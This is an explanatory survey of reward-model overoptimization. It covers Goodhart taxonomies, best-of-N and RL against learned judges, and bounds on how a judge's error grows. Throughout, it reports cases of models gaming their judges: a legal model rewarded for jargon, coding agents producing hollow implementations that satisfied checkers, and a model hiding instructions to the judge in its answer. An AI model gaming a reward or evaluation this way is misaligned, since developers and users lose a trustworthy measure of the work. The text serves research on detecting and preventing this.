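# Optimizing outputs against a learned judge: extremal Goodhart, the tails of judge error, and whether there is a sharp capability threshold

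## How outputs are optimized against a judge, and the argument that its errors take over

After a language model has learned to imitate text, its developers usually train it further, or filter its outputs, according to how well those outputs score. A short script can score an answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a program that comes with tests. No script can score an essay or a piece of advice, and people cannot read every output that a training run produces, so developers use a second model to score them. The second model is a learned judge, or judge for short, and the model it scores is the player (most papers call it the policy).

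Judges make mistakes, so a search for high-scoring outputs will find some that the judge has overrated. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A further argument is that under strong enough optimization, the highest scores mostly reflect the judge's mistakes, and that this is unavoidable once the player is capable enough.

### Judges, players and errors

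The classic judge is a reward model. In the usual method, described by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, people compare pairs of outputs, and a language model with an extra numerical output learns to predict which one they will prefer. The alternative is to prompt an ordinary language model to grade. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, showed each judge a school mathematics problem with a proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. The score was how strongly the judge favoured Yes over No, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked their judge about each output eight times and used the share of favourable votes. For open-ended tasks, the prompt often contains a rubric. The judge then assesses each criterion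 separately, and the developer combines the results into one number, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes.

The boundary between the two kinds has blurred. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists a third family, generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces number-only reward models with a rubric-guided generative judge. The player itself does the judging, so that training improves both abilities together. The argument doesn't depend on the kind of judge, so "judge" here covers them all.

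*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the judge's score as U = V + X, where V is the output's quality, meaning what the developer wants, and X is the judge's error. In an example from Wang's training logs, the problem was to find how many pictures three children drew in total. The player correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge gave the answer 0.82 out of 1. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then V = 0, X = 0.82 and U = 0.82. A wrong or bad output that the judge accepts, like this one, is a false positive. Errors can also be negative. For example, a correct answer with a score of 0.3 has X = −0.7.

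The equation U = V + X holds for any judge, because X is defined as U minus V. A claim about how X behaves, for example that it is independent of V, is an additional assumption.

In ordinary use the developer sees U and never V. Researchers have two ways to see V. Wang, Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics problems with known answers and hid the answers from the judge. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard, trained smaller judges on its preferences, and took its scores as V. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, did the same with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. A gold judge makes the experiment cheap, but the experiment then ignores any gap between the gold judge and what people want.

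### Best-of-N

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is to have the player write N outputs to the same prompt, then keep the one the judge scores highest. This involves no training.

Even modest values of N reach far into the tail of the scores. Each output that the player might write to a prompt has a rank u by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner falls below rank u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, N u^(N−1). *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis of best-of-N from this density. The share of winners from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^N, or 47% at N = 64. A defect confined to that top 1% can therefore affect nearly half of the outputs the developer keeps, while barely changing the judge's average accuracy.

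| N | Winners from the top 1% of scores | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.9 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs from the starting model's. It is the average, over the optimized outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability after optimization to its probability before, and it is in nats when the logarithm is natural. The standard formula for best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N, which at N = 64 gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Many earlier papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The bound is very close to the true divergence when each output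 is so improbable that the N draws almost never repeat, as with long texts. It is far too high at large N for a model that can only answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Because the formula grows with the logarithm of N, even large increases in N move the distribution only a little. Gao and colleagues went up to N = 60,000 and reached about 10 nats.

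*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a player has only three possible outputs to a prompt. It writes A and B 49% of the time each, and C the remaining 2%. Their qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so its errors are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24. The judge looks useful on 98% of what the player writes, because it correctly ranks A above B, but it gives its highest score to C, the worst output.

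In the example, a single draw has an average quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.84, because it mostly picks A over B and the batch seldom contains C. At N = 64, 73% of batches contain C, which is selected whenever it appears. Average quality falls to 0.54, well below that of a single draw, even though the average score rises at each stage, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.63. When more optimization pressure raises the score while quality falls, this is called overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues measured it in real reward models.

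### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the player. In each of Wang's training steps, the player wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and the judge scored all 64. The algorithm then adjusted the player to make answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The adjusted player wrote the answers for the next step. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and Liu and colleagues' runs lasted up to 1,200.

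Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the changes can accumulate. After many steps, the model can commonly produce an output that the starting model would in practice never have produced. Best-of-N can only return something that the starting model wrote in N attempts.

Developers can use a KL penalty to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. Training then maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami and colleagues give the optimal solution, in which each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(U/β), where U is the output's score. In the example with three outputs, C scores only slightly higher than A and starts out much less likely, so C becomes more likely than A only once β falls below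 about 0.006. With no penalty, a perfect optimizer produces only C.

Many recent training runs have no penalty, so nothing in their objective limits drift from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. DAPO checks answers by rule, so it has no learned judge to exploit. But Wang trained against a learned judge without the penalty, and so did Liu and colleagues, who had found that adding the penalty did not improve results.

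Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In two of Wang's runs, a player with 1.5 billion parameters had reached a KL divergence of 13.5 to 15.8 nats by the time it was regularly fooling a judge with 7 billion. By the standard formula, best-of-N would need about two million draws per prompt to reach even 13.5 nats. This comparison is loose, because a player can drift in ways that don't affect its score, and a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the pressure that different methods apply. Within one method, it is a good measure of pressure, as are N and the number of training steps.

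### Heavy and light tails

How to interpret a very high score depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under every exponential decay. Formally, for every t > 0, the product e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases. All other distributions are light-tailed.

Adult height has a light tail because it roughly follows a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, fewer than one in a hundred of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. Wealth has a heavy tail because large fortunes roughly follow a power law. Someone with more than ten billion dollars is about as likely to have more than twenty billion as someone with more than one billion is to have more than two billion.

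The difference is clearest in sums. Two strangers with a combined height of 4.2 metres are probably each about 2.1 metres tall, but if two strangers have a combined fortune of 100 billion dollars, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it. A score is also a sum, of quality and error, and the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an early version of the work by Kwa and colleagues, examines which of the two accounts for an extreme score.

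A score between 0 and 1 is bounded, so it cannot strictly have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed in effect if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits them well over the range they cover.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a judge's errors to take over combines claims about the optimization, the judge and the player:

1. Optimization pressure moves the player's outputs into regions that were rare under the starting model.
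2. The judge errs more in those regions than it does on ordinary outputs.
3. An extreme score there is due more to error than to quality.
4. A more capable player gets further into such regions.

Conclusion: beyond some capability gap between player and judge, exploitation of the judge is unavoidable.

The gap here is the player's ability minus the judge's. Some experiments count it the other way round.

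The argument needs premise 3 as well as premise 2. A judge that marked down everything unfamiliar would also err more in rare regions, but the outputs it marked down would not be selected. Exploitation requires errors that are positive and large enough to outweigh differences in quality among the outputs that win. Premise 4 connects optimization pressure to capability. Without it, the argument would only be a reason to stop optimizing early, however capable the player is.

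Versions of this argument differ in strength. Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the player, which they consider the setting most relevant to overseeing future systems. Wang calls this the gap account and contrasts it with a rival, the judge account, in which the judge's own quality determines how fast and how far exploitation goes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that once players surpass their judge, they move directly into its blind spots, and that this marks a "phase transition".

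Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result related to this conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study an agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective, such as a reward model learned from people's choices, and prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capability produces valuable outcomes.

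Whether exploitation is unavoidable and whether it is sudden are separate questions, and the premises might support one claim without the other. Exploitation is unavoidable if, for any given judge, a large enough gap always causes it. It is sudden if there is a sharp threshold, meaning a narrow range of capability across which exploitation goes from minor to dominant. In the example with three outputs, exploitation is unavoidable as pressure increases, but it is not sudden. The bad output C wins 28% of the time at N = 16, 73% at N = 64 and 99% at N = 256, so it takes over gradually. Greater capability could have the same gradual effect, or it could cause a jump. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) also separates the two claims. It proves that some exploitation persists under any finite system of evaluation, but presents its capability threshold, beyond which an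 agent may actively undermine the evaluation, only as a conjecture.

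## Extremal Goodhart and the other ways a measure fails under optimization

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument describe a measure failing because outputs move to where the judge is unreliable. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, superficial signs of quality dominate the score there. But a measure can also fail on ordinary outputs because of noise. The two failures follow different mathematics, so results about one don't automatically apply to the other.

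### Four mechanisms

The usual terms come from Scott Garrabrant's forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which distinguishes four ways a measure can fail under optimization and illustrates them with height as a measure of basketball ability.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a judge's score U is the true quality V plus random noise X, an output with a very high score is probably good, but it probably also got a lucky error that made it score higher than it deserved. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who was 6′3″ at the time Garrabrant wrote. In the simplest case, the noise is independent of quality. Gao and colleagues show that if both are also normally distributed, the expected share of a high score's excess over the average that comes from quality is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). If the noise has half the variance of quality,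 an output that scores 3 points above average is expected to be 2 points better than average. Expected quality still rises with the score, so the highest-scoring output remains the best choice. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four mechanisms and also the hardest to avoid.

Causal Goodhart occurs when score and quality are correlated, but optimization raises the score in a way that doesn't affect quality. Garrabrant's example is a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example for a learned judge. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the judge learns to reward length, and the player learns to write longer answers that are no more informative. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a legal reasoning model whose training score rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon.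 Over the second half of training, that score averaged 1.02, while the true reward averaged 0.03.

According to Garrabrant, causal Goodhart disappears if the optimizer only samples outputs and chooses among them, as best-of-N does. Best-of-N picks long answers from a model whose long answers are more informative. Reinforcement learning changes how the model writes, so it can break the link between length and information.

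Extremal Goodhart occurs when extreme scores belong to outputs unlike the ones on which people observed the correlation between score and quality. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder, and needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's mathematical version, score and quality follow a correlated normal distribution, but no point can lie outside a circle. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both averages are 0, both standard deviations are 1, and the circle has radius 4 and is centred on the average. The circle excludes fewer than 1% of points and barely changes the correlation. Moderate selection improves quality, which averages about 2.0 among outputs that score 2.5. But quality cannot exceed 1.7 at a score of 3.6, and at the maximum score of 4 it is exactly 0, no better than the average output.

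Length can also produce an extremal failure. If longer answers are better throughout the judge's training data, the judge learns to score longer answers higher at any length, and the player keeps lengthening its answers past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

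Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goal, which it pursues by making high scores coincide with what it wants. Aspiring basketball professionals might lie about their height, and a model might hide an instruction to the judge in its answer. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for such strategies, but thought adversarial Goodhart could plausibly bring abrupt changes that break the trends they measured.

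### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. One is model insufficiency, in which the same relationship between features and quality holds everywhere, but the measure captures only a simplified version of it. The simplification is accurate within the range of the data and gets worse further outside it. Suppose an answer of L hundred words has quality L − L²/10, and a judge trained only on answers of up to 100 words gives each answer a score of L. The judge is off by at most 0.1 on its training data. Quality peaks at 500 words, where it is 2.5 and the score is 5. At 1,000 words, quality is 0 and the score is 10.

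In a change of regime, the relationship between the measure and the goal is different in the extreme region, so a measure can be exactly right on all ordinary cases and still fail. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A judge with this problem would grade readable answers correctly but give near-perfect scores to certain strings of gibberish.

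The two need different remedies. With enough precise data, a better judge could in principle learn the L²/10 term from short answers alone. But data on readable answers, however much we collected, would not show what the judge does with gibberish.

### What weak optimization can reveal

A developer who knows how noisy a judge is can correct for regressional error in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with what is already known about typical quality. Usually this only lowers expectations, but sometimes it leads to a better choice of output. In the paper's example, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the measure adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. An output that scores 11.2 then almost certainly has a quality of 1.2, and one that scores −8.5 almost certainly has a quality of 1.5. The Bayes estimate therefore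 ranks the second output higher, despite its much lower score.

Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the measure may show no sign of failing under weak optimization. Demski and Garrabrant liken the difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation. A Bayes estimate would still work in principle, but only with a prior that accounts for what goes wrong in regions nobody has examined. They doubt that any prior can be trusted to do this for outputs that an optimizer has selected because they score well under that prior.

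The earlier example with three outputs shows how hard such a failure can be to detect. The bad output C makes up 2% of what the player writes, so a developer who carefully checks 20 random outputs has a two-thirds chance of never seeing it. Best-of-4 even improves quality.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe extremal failure as a sharp change in behaviour. The example doesn't support this, because C takes over gradually as N grows. They add that, as a rough rule, the four mechanisms appear in this order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If so, a developer who has dealt with noise has dealt with only the earliest of the four failures.

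### Objections to the taxonomy

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad. Its author wonders, for example, whether an AI that deceives the people who assess it belongs in the same category as executives who inflated earnings reports to collect bonuses.

The post's other main complaint is that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. Charles Goodhart originally remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. Pure noise doesn't cause such a collapse. Very tall players are still better on average than tall ones, and height is as good a measure as before. The author would prefer to keep the name for failures beyond the loss that any imperfect measure causes. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the original authors discussed.

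*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies cases by what happens to quality as optimization pushes the score higher. In the "benign" category, the score stops correlating with quality among the very highest scores, but quality keeps rising towards its maximum. Normally distributed noise falls in this category, so the scheme separates it from the harmful cases. In the "weak" category, quality stays below a ceiling that is lower than its maximum, and in the "strong" category it falls to its minimum.

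In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz describes a typology from the research group Convergence Analysis that leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Under this typology, a case is a Goodhart failure only if the optimizer would have acted differently had it known the truth. By that test, picking the output that a merely noisy judge scores highest is usually not a Goodhart failure.

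The "adversarial" category is still too broad. Mateusz treats it as one case of an even broader category, in which the environment changes between learning and acting. Majka and El-Mhamdi's outcomes don't distinguish between mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant had already made the most useful division. In one group of cases, an agent with its own aims exploits a measure that it knows someone else will use. In the other, which they call cobra effects, the person in charge rewards the agent according to the measure. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. Training a player on a judge's scores fits the cobra pattern and requires no hostile intent. The player's search can then produce any of the other failures, including the extremal one.

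Recent papers also use the terms loosely. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines regressional Goodhart as a correlation that weakens under optimization pressure. That is closer to Garrabrant's extremal kind. The paper uses "extremal" only for cases where more optimization makes the true outcome worse, such as the 2,243 runs in which agents produced hollow implementations that satisfied the checker.

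### The heavy-tail theorems model the regressional case

Premise 3 holds that an extreme score in a rare region is due more to error than to quality. Its best-known mathematical support comes from theorems about heavy-tailed errors, by Kwa and colleagues and by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that these analyses assumed that the error is independent of quality. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider errors whose tail depends on quality, and some of Kwa and colleagues' results about KL divergence don't need independence. The theorems that describe what happens to quality as the score threshold rises do need independence.

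Independence means that the judge's errors have the same distribution on excellent, mediocre and terrible outputs. This is the regressional model, and Kwa and colleagues have said in forum discussions of their work that they set out to study this case. One of them added that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but they weren't trying to model it. The theorems therefore do not formalize the claim that judges become unreliable in unfamiliar regions.

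The assumption that errors are independent of quality also limits how bad the outcome can be. A better output needs a smaller error in its favor to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to reach that score as a worse one. Selecting for high scores therefore can't push average quality below that of an unselected output, however heavy the tails of the error. Extremal failure can push it lower. In the example with three outputs, strong selection ends at C, the worst of them.

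The same example can show each failure without the other. It comes from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, where the judge has no noise and its score is 60% quality and 40% a spurious feature that C has in abundance. If we replace this judge with one that has no blind spot but is very noisy, the score is the true quality plus or minus 0.5, decided by a fresh coin flip for each output.

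| N | Average quality, noisy judge | Average quality, noise-free judge that overrates C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 256 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The noisy judge's errors are always 0.5 in size, larger than any error of the other judge, and its winners at N = 64 score 1.4 with a true quality of only 0.9. Yet the developer gets the best available output nearly every time. At N = 4 the noise-free judge looks slightly better, and by N = 64 it has done serious damage. (Garrabrant's looser wording, under which any gap between score and quality counts as regressional, would put both judges in that category, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower definition.)

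### When the measure leaves something out

Quality can also collapse without noise or heavy tails when the measure ignores part of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, and the optimizer's objective counts only some of the attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. True quality is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and the score being optimized counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 on each of these two and 7 on each of the others, for a total quality of 16. As the optimizer shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the system passes through 5 on all four, where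 total quality reaches its maximum of 20. The optimizer keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which brings total quality down to 14.1. The score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

In terms of U = V + X, the error here is minus the sum of the two omitted attributes. It rises from −14 to 0 because the optimizer removes the part of quality that the objective leaves out. Error therefore depends on quality by construction, which violates the independence assumption. Gao and colleagues think this setting resembles the extremal failures of reward models.

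In the illustration, the loss is limited because the neglected attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor the loss can be unlimited, whatever optimization algorithm is used. Roughly, this happens if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or terrible, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that holding the omitted attributes fixed avoids the problem, because any gain in the score is then a gain in quality. Repeatedly revising the objective to count whatever currently matters most also works, provided the optimizer wastes no resources and moves slowly between revisions.

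The paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. The unlimited loss probably doesn't carry over to judges, since there is a limit to how bad a single essay can be. A simpler theorem in the paper carries over better. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimizer could raise the score by sacrificing a little more of it. This theorem would apply to a judge that rewards fluency and detail but cannot check accuracy, if accuracy competes with them for the player's limited space and effort. Where an accurate answer is just as easy to write as an inaccurate one, the player gains nothing by giving up accuracy, so the theorem doesn't apply.

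## Why a judge's errors can grow away from its training data

Premise 1 is that optimization moves a player's outputs into regions that were rare under the starting model, and premise 2 is that the judge errs more there. An inequality connects the two by limiting how far the judge's average error can rise as the outputs move, but the limit soon becomes too loose to rule out any level of error. This looseness doesn't establish premise 2, because the judge might still be accurate in unfamiliar regions.

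### What training guarantees

Developers train a reward model by lowering its average loss on a set of comparisons. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves a version of the standard guarantee for this procedure. If there are enough independent comparisons from one fixed distribution, and scores have a limited range, the average loss on the training set is close to the average loss over the whole distribution. Even when both averages are low, the error on any single rare output can be large.

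Two judges that score outputs from 0 to 1 can have the same mean squared error, 0.0001, but make very different errors. One is off by 0.01 on every output. The other is perfect except that it gives a score of 1 to a kind of worthless output that makes up one in 10,000 of what the player writes. Testing would hardly expose this blind spot. Gao and colleagues set aside 10,000 comparisons to test their reward models, and a test of that size, with 20,000 outputs, would include about two from the blind spot.

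Even the average error can be hard to establish. It depends on true quality, which comparisons alone typically don't reveal, as Tang, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. A language model prompted to grade has no training guarantee of this kind, because nobody fitted it to scores for the player's outputs.

### How far the average error can rise

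Let p(y) be the probability of output y before optimization and p′(y) its probability afterwards. Their ratio, w(y) = p′(y)/p(y), is the density ratio. The average error after optimization is the sum of p′(y)·X(y) over all outputs, which equals the sum of p(y)·w(y)·X(y). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so:

average error after ≤ √(average of w² before) × √(average of X² before)

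Tang and colleagues prove this bound for reward models. The last term is the root-mean-square error before optimization. The term in front of it is an amplification factor, which is 1 if optimization changes nothing and grows as the player produces more outputs that were rare before optimization.

Suppose optimization leads the player to write only outputs from the blind spot. The density ratio w is then 10,000 on those outputs and 0 on all others, so the average of w² is 10,000 and the amplification factor is 100. The bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the judge with the blind spot reaches it, with an average error of 1. The judge that is off by 0.01 everywhere has the same bound, but its average error is still 0.01. A developer who knew only the root-mean-square error and the amplification factor could not tell which of these judges they had.

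The factor can become very large in reinforcement learning, because it is always at least e^(KL/2). In Wang's runs, the player had moved at least 13.5 nats from its starting point by the time it was regularly fooling its judge, so the factor was at least 850. If the judge's root-mean-square error were 0.01 at the start, the bound would be above 8, on a scale from 0 to 1.

There is a gap between premises 1 and 2, because premise 1 is about outputs that are rare under the starting model, while a reward model's accuracy depends on which outputs are rare in its own training data. That data often comes from several players. If a tenth of it came from a player that writes like the optimized one, for the same prompts, no density ratio could exceed 10. The factor would then be at most √10, or about 3.2, however far the optimized player had moved from its starting point.

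Tang and colleagues show that the overall factor is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in outputs. If medical questions make up 10% of the judge's training prompts but half of the prompts in use, the factor for prompts is about 1.7 before any optimization.

### Best-of-N and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply this reasoning to best-of-N. An output can win only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds N, which limits the amplification factor to √N. Premise 1 holds only weakly here. At N = 64, an output that the player writes once in a million tries can win at most 64 times in a million.

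How much the search can gain depends on coverage, meaning how often the starting model already writes the good outputs. Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a better target player and measure coverage by the average of w², this time with the target's probabilities in the numerator. A high average means poor coverage. For example, if the target always writes one excellent output, which the starting model writes with probability 1/C, the average is C.

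Let ε be the judge's root-mean-square error on the starting model's outputs, and let quality range from 0 to 1. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the paper guarantees that best-of-N falls short of the target by at most C/N + ε√N. The C/N term shrinks because larger batches are more likely to contain a good output. The ε√N term grows because larger batches also contain more of the judge's errors. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches its minimum of 0.19 at about N = 160 and rises to 1 by N = 10,000. A developer who knew C and ε could choose N accordingly, but Huang and colleagues warn that in practice it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for individual prompts.

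The paper also proves lower bounds on the worst-case shortfall. For any rule that selects outputs using the judge's scores, there is some combination of judge and true quality for which the rule falls short of the target by at least ¼ε√C. With C = 100 and ε = 0.04, that is 0.1, and no amount of computation removes it. But the proof uses a judge that gives every output the same score, and it assigns high quality to outputs the rule seldom selects. The shortfall comes from missing information, not from the player exploiting the judge's errors.

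Another lower bound applies only to best-of-N and does involve exploitation. It shows that the ε√N part of the guarantee can be real. The simplest construction has three outputs, and with N = 100, C = 10 and ε = 0.05 it looks like this:

| Output | Probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Excellent | 10% | 1 | 0.89 |
| Overrated | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 |

A single draw has an average quality of 0.10. Best-of-N raises the average to about 0.90 at N = 35, but it falls to 0.80 at N = 100 and approaches 0.5 as N grows further, because the overrated output wins nearly every time. This is clear overoptimization, yet even unlimited search leaves average quality five times as high as that of a single draw.

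The construction also changes with N, because it gives the overrated output probability 1/(2N). For one fixed judge, the damage stops growing once that output nearly always wins. The lower bound therefore shows that a low average error does not rule out overoptimization, but it does not establish how many judges are prone to it. This bound is also specific to best-of-N. A more cautious, "pessimistic" selection rule in the same paper matches the general lower bound up to a constant.

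### Extrapolating from answer length

In these constructions, the authors choose where the judge errs. Extrapolation is a reason to expect such errors in practice. Gao and colleagues' example of answer length shows how these errors can grow.

Suppose the lengths of the answers in a judge's training data are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Quality rises by 0.1 for every 50 words up to 300 words and then stays level. The judge has learned a straight line, so it adds 0.1 for every 50 words at any length. Only 2.3% of the training answers are longer than 300 words, and the judge overrates those by less than 0.04 on average. Its root-mean-square error across all the training answers is about 0.008, and the training data contains little that would correct the judge.

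Suppose optimization raises the average length to 400 words with the same spread. The judge's average error becomes 0.20, which is 26 times the original root-mean-square error. The bound would have allowed a much larger increase. Its amplification factor is e^(d²/2) when a normal distribution shifts by d standard deviations, which is almost 3,000 for the shift of 4 standard deviations here.

If the training data contained no answers above some length, the density ratio for longer answers would be infinite and the bound would give no limit. Tang and colleagues assume this doesn't happen. Language models give nearly every text some small probability, so in practice the ratio is more likely to be very large than infinite.

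A straight line fits the training data almost as well as a curve that levels off at 300 words. Which one the judge learns depends on its design and its earlier training. A judge that had learned to recognize useful information would stop rewarding length once longer answers added nothing useful, even if its training data included no long answers.

An error of this kind need not favour bad outputs either. In the example, quality stays level beyond 300 words, so the only drawback of the longer answers is that they take more time to read. Real harm requires quality to fall as answers get longer, as in the earlier example, where quality peaked at 500 words.

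### How a 2% output wins

In the three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the judge's error gives the highest score to the worst output, C, which makes up only 2% of what the player writes. The judge puts a weight of 0.6 on quality and 0.4 on a spurious feature, which has a value of 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C. A therefore scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, B scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, and C scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64. Score and quality still have a correlation of 0.88 over everything the player writes before optimization.

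The judge's error on C, +0.24, is smaller in size than its error on A, −0.28. C wins because the errors differ by 0.52, slightly more than the 0.50 difference in quality. Premise 2 describes only the size of the errors, and that doesn't decide which output wins.

Adding the same constant to every score never changes which output wins, so we can remove the judge's average error by adding 0.19 to each score. The errors are then −0.09 for A, +0.07 for B and +0.43 for C, with a root-mean-square of 0.10. If the player writes only C, the amplification factor is √50, or about 7.1, so the bound on the average error is 0.71. The actual average error is 0.43.

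Small changes to the example reverse the outcome. If the error on C were −0.43 instead of +0.43, the bound would be the same but C would never win. If the judge gave quality a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.60, A would beat C by 0.634 to 0.628, and strong optimization would select the best output. The bound would still allow an error large enough to make C win.

### Judges that stay accurate

Optimization mostly selects outputs with very high scores, so a judge's accuracy on those outputs matters more than its overall accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyze this in *Chasing the Tail* for training with a KL penalty, assuming that the judge's score depends only on true quality. In their model, when the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, 63% of the optimized model's outputs score in the top 10% of the starting model's range of outputs, even though the KL divergence is only 1.3 nats. They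 calculate that, at moderate KL divergence, optimizing against a judge that ranks the best 10% of outputs correctly and scrambles the rest below them works nearly as well as optimizing against a perfect judge.

They also find that performance collapses under strong optimization if the judge reverses the order of the best outputs. The size of the drop depends on how many outputs it reverses. If it reverses only the top 10%, even unlimited optimization ends with an output better than 90% of what the starting model writes. The result is worse than no optimization only if the judge ranks a poor output at the top, as it does with C.

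Judging the best outputs accurately is difficult because the player seldom writes excellent ones for the judge to learn from. Developers can take examples from a stronger model, but Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on them may learn superficial features of that model's writing. They instead use the examples to write rubrics, which restrict the judge to features that matter for quality.

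Some existing judges still improve accuracy under heavy search. Huang and colleagues had the model Mistral-7B answer school mathematics problems and used each of four reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers. With that many answers, the bound allows the judge's error to grow by a factor of up to 90. Compared with a single answer, accuracy was 12% lower in relative terms with the smallest reward model, and 22%, 58% and 64% higher with the other three.

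A gain at N = 8,192 doesn't rule out a decline from an earlier peak, but with some combinations of judge and task, accuracy never declined as N grew. For one problem, the paper plots the scores of answers from another small model, Gemma 2 2B. The strongest judge scored a correct answer above every wrong one, so choosing the highest-scoring answer always gives a correct answer when N is large enough.

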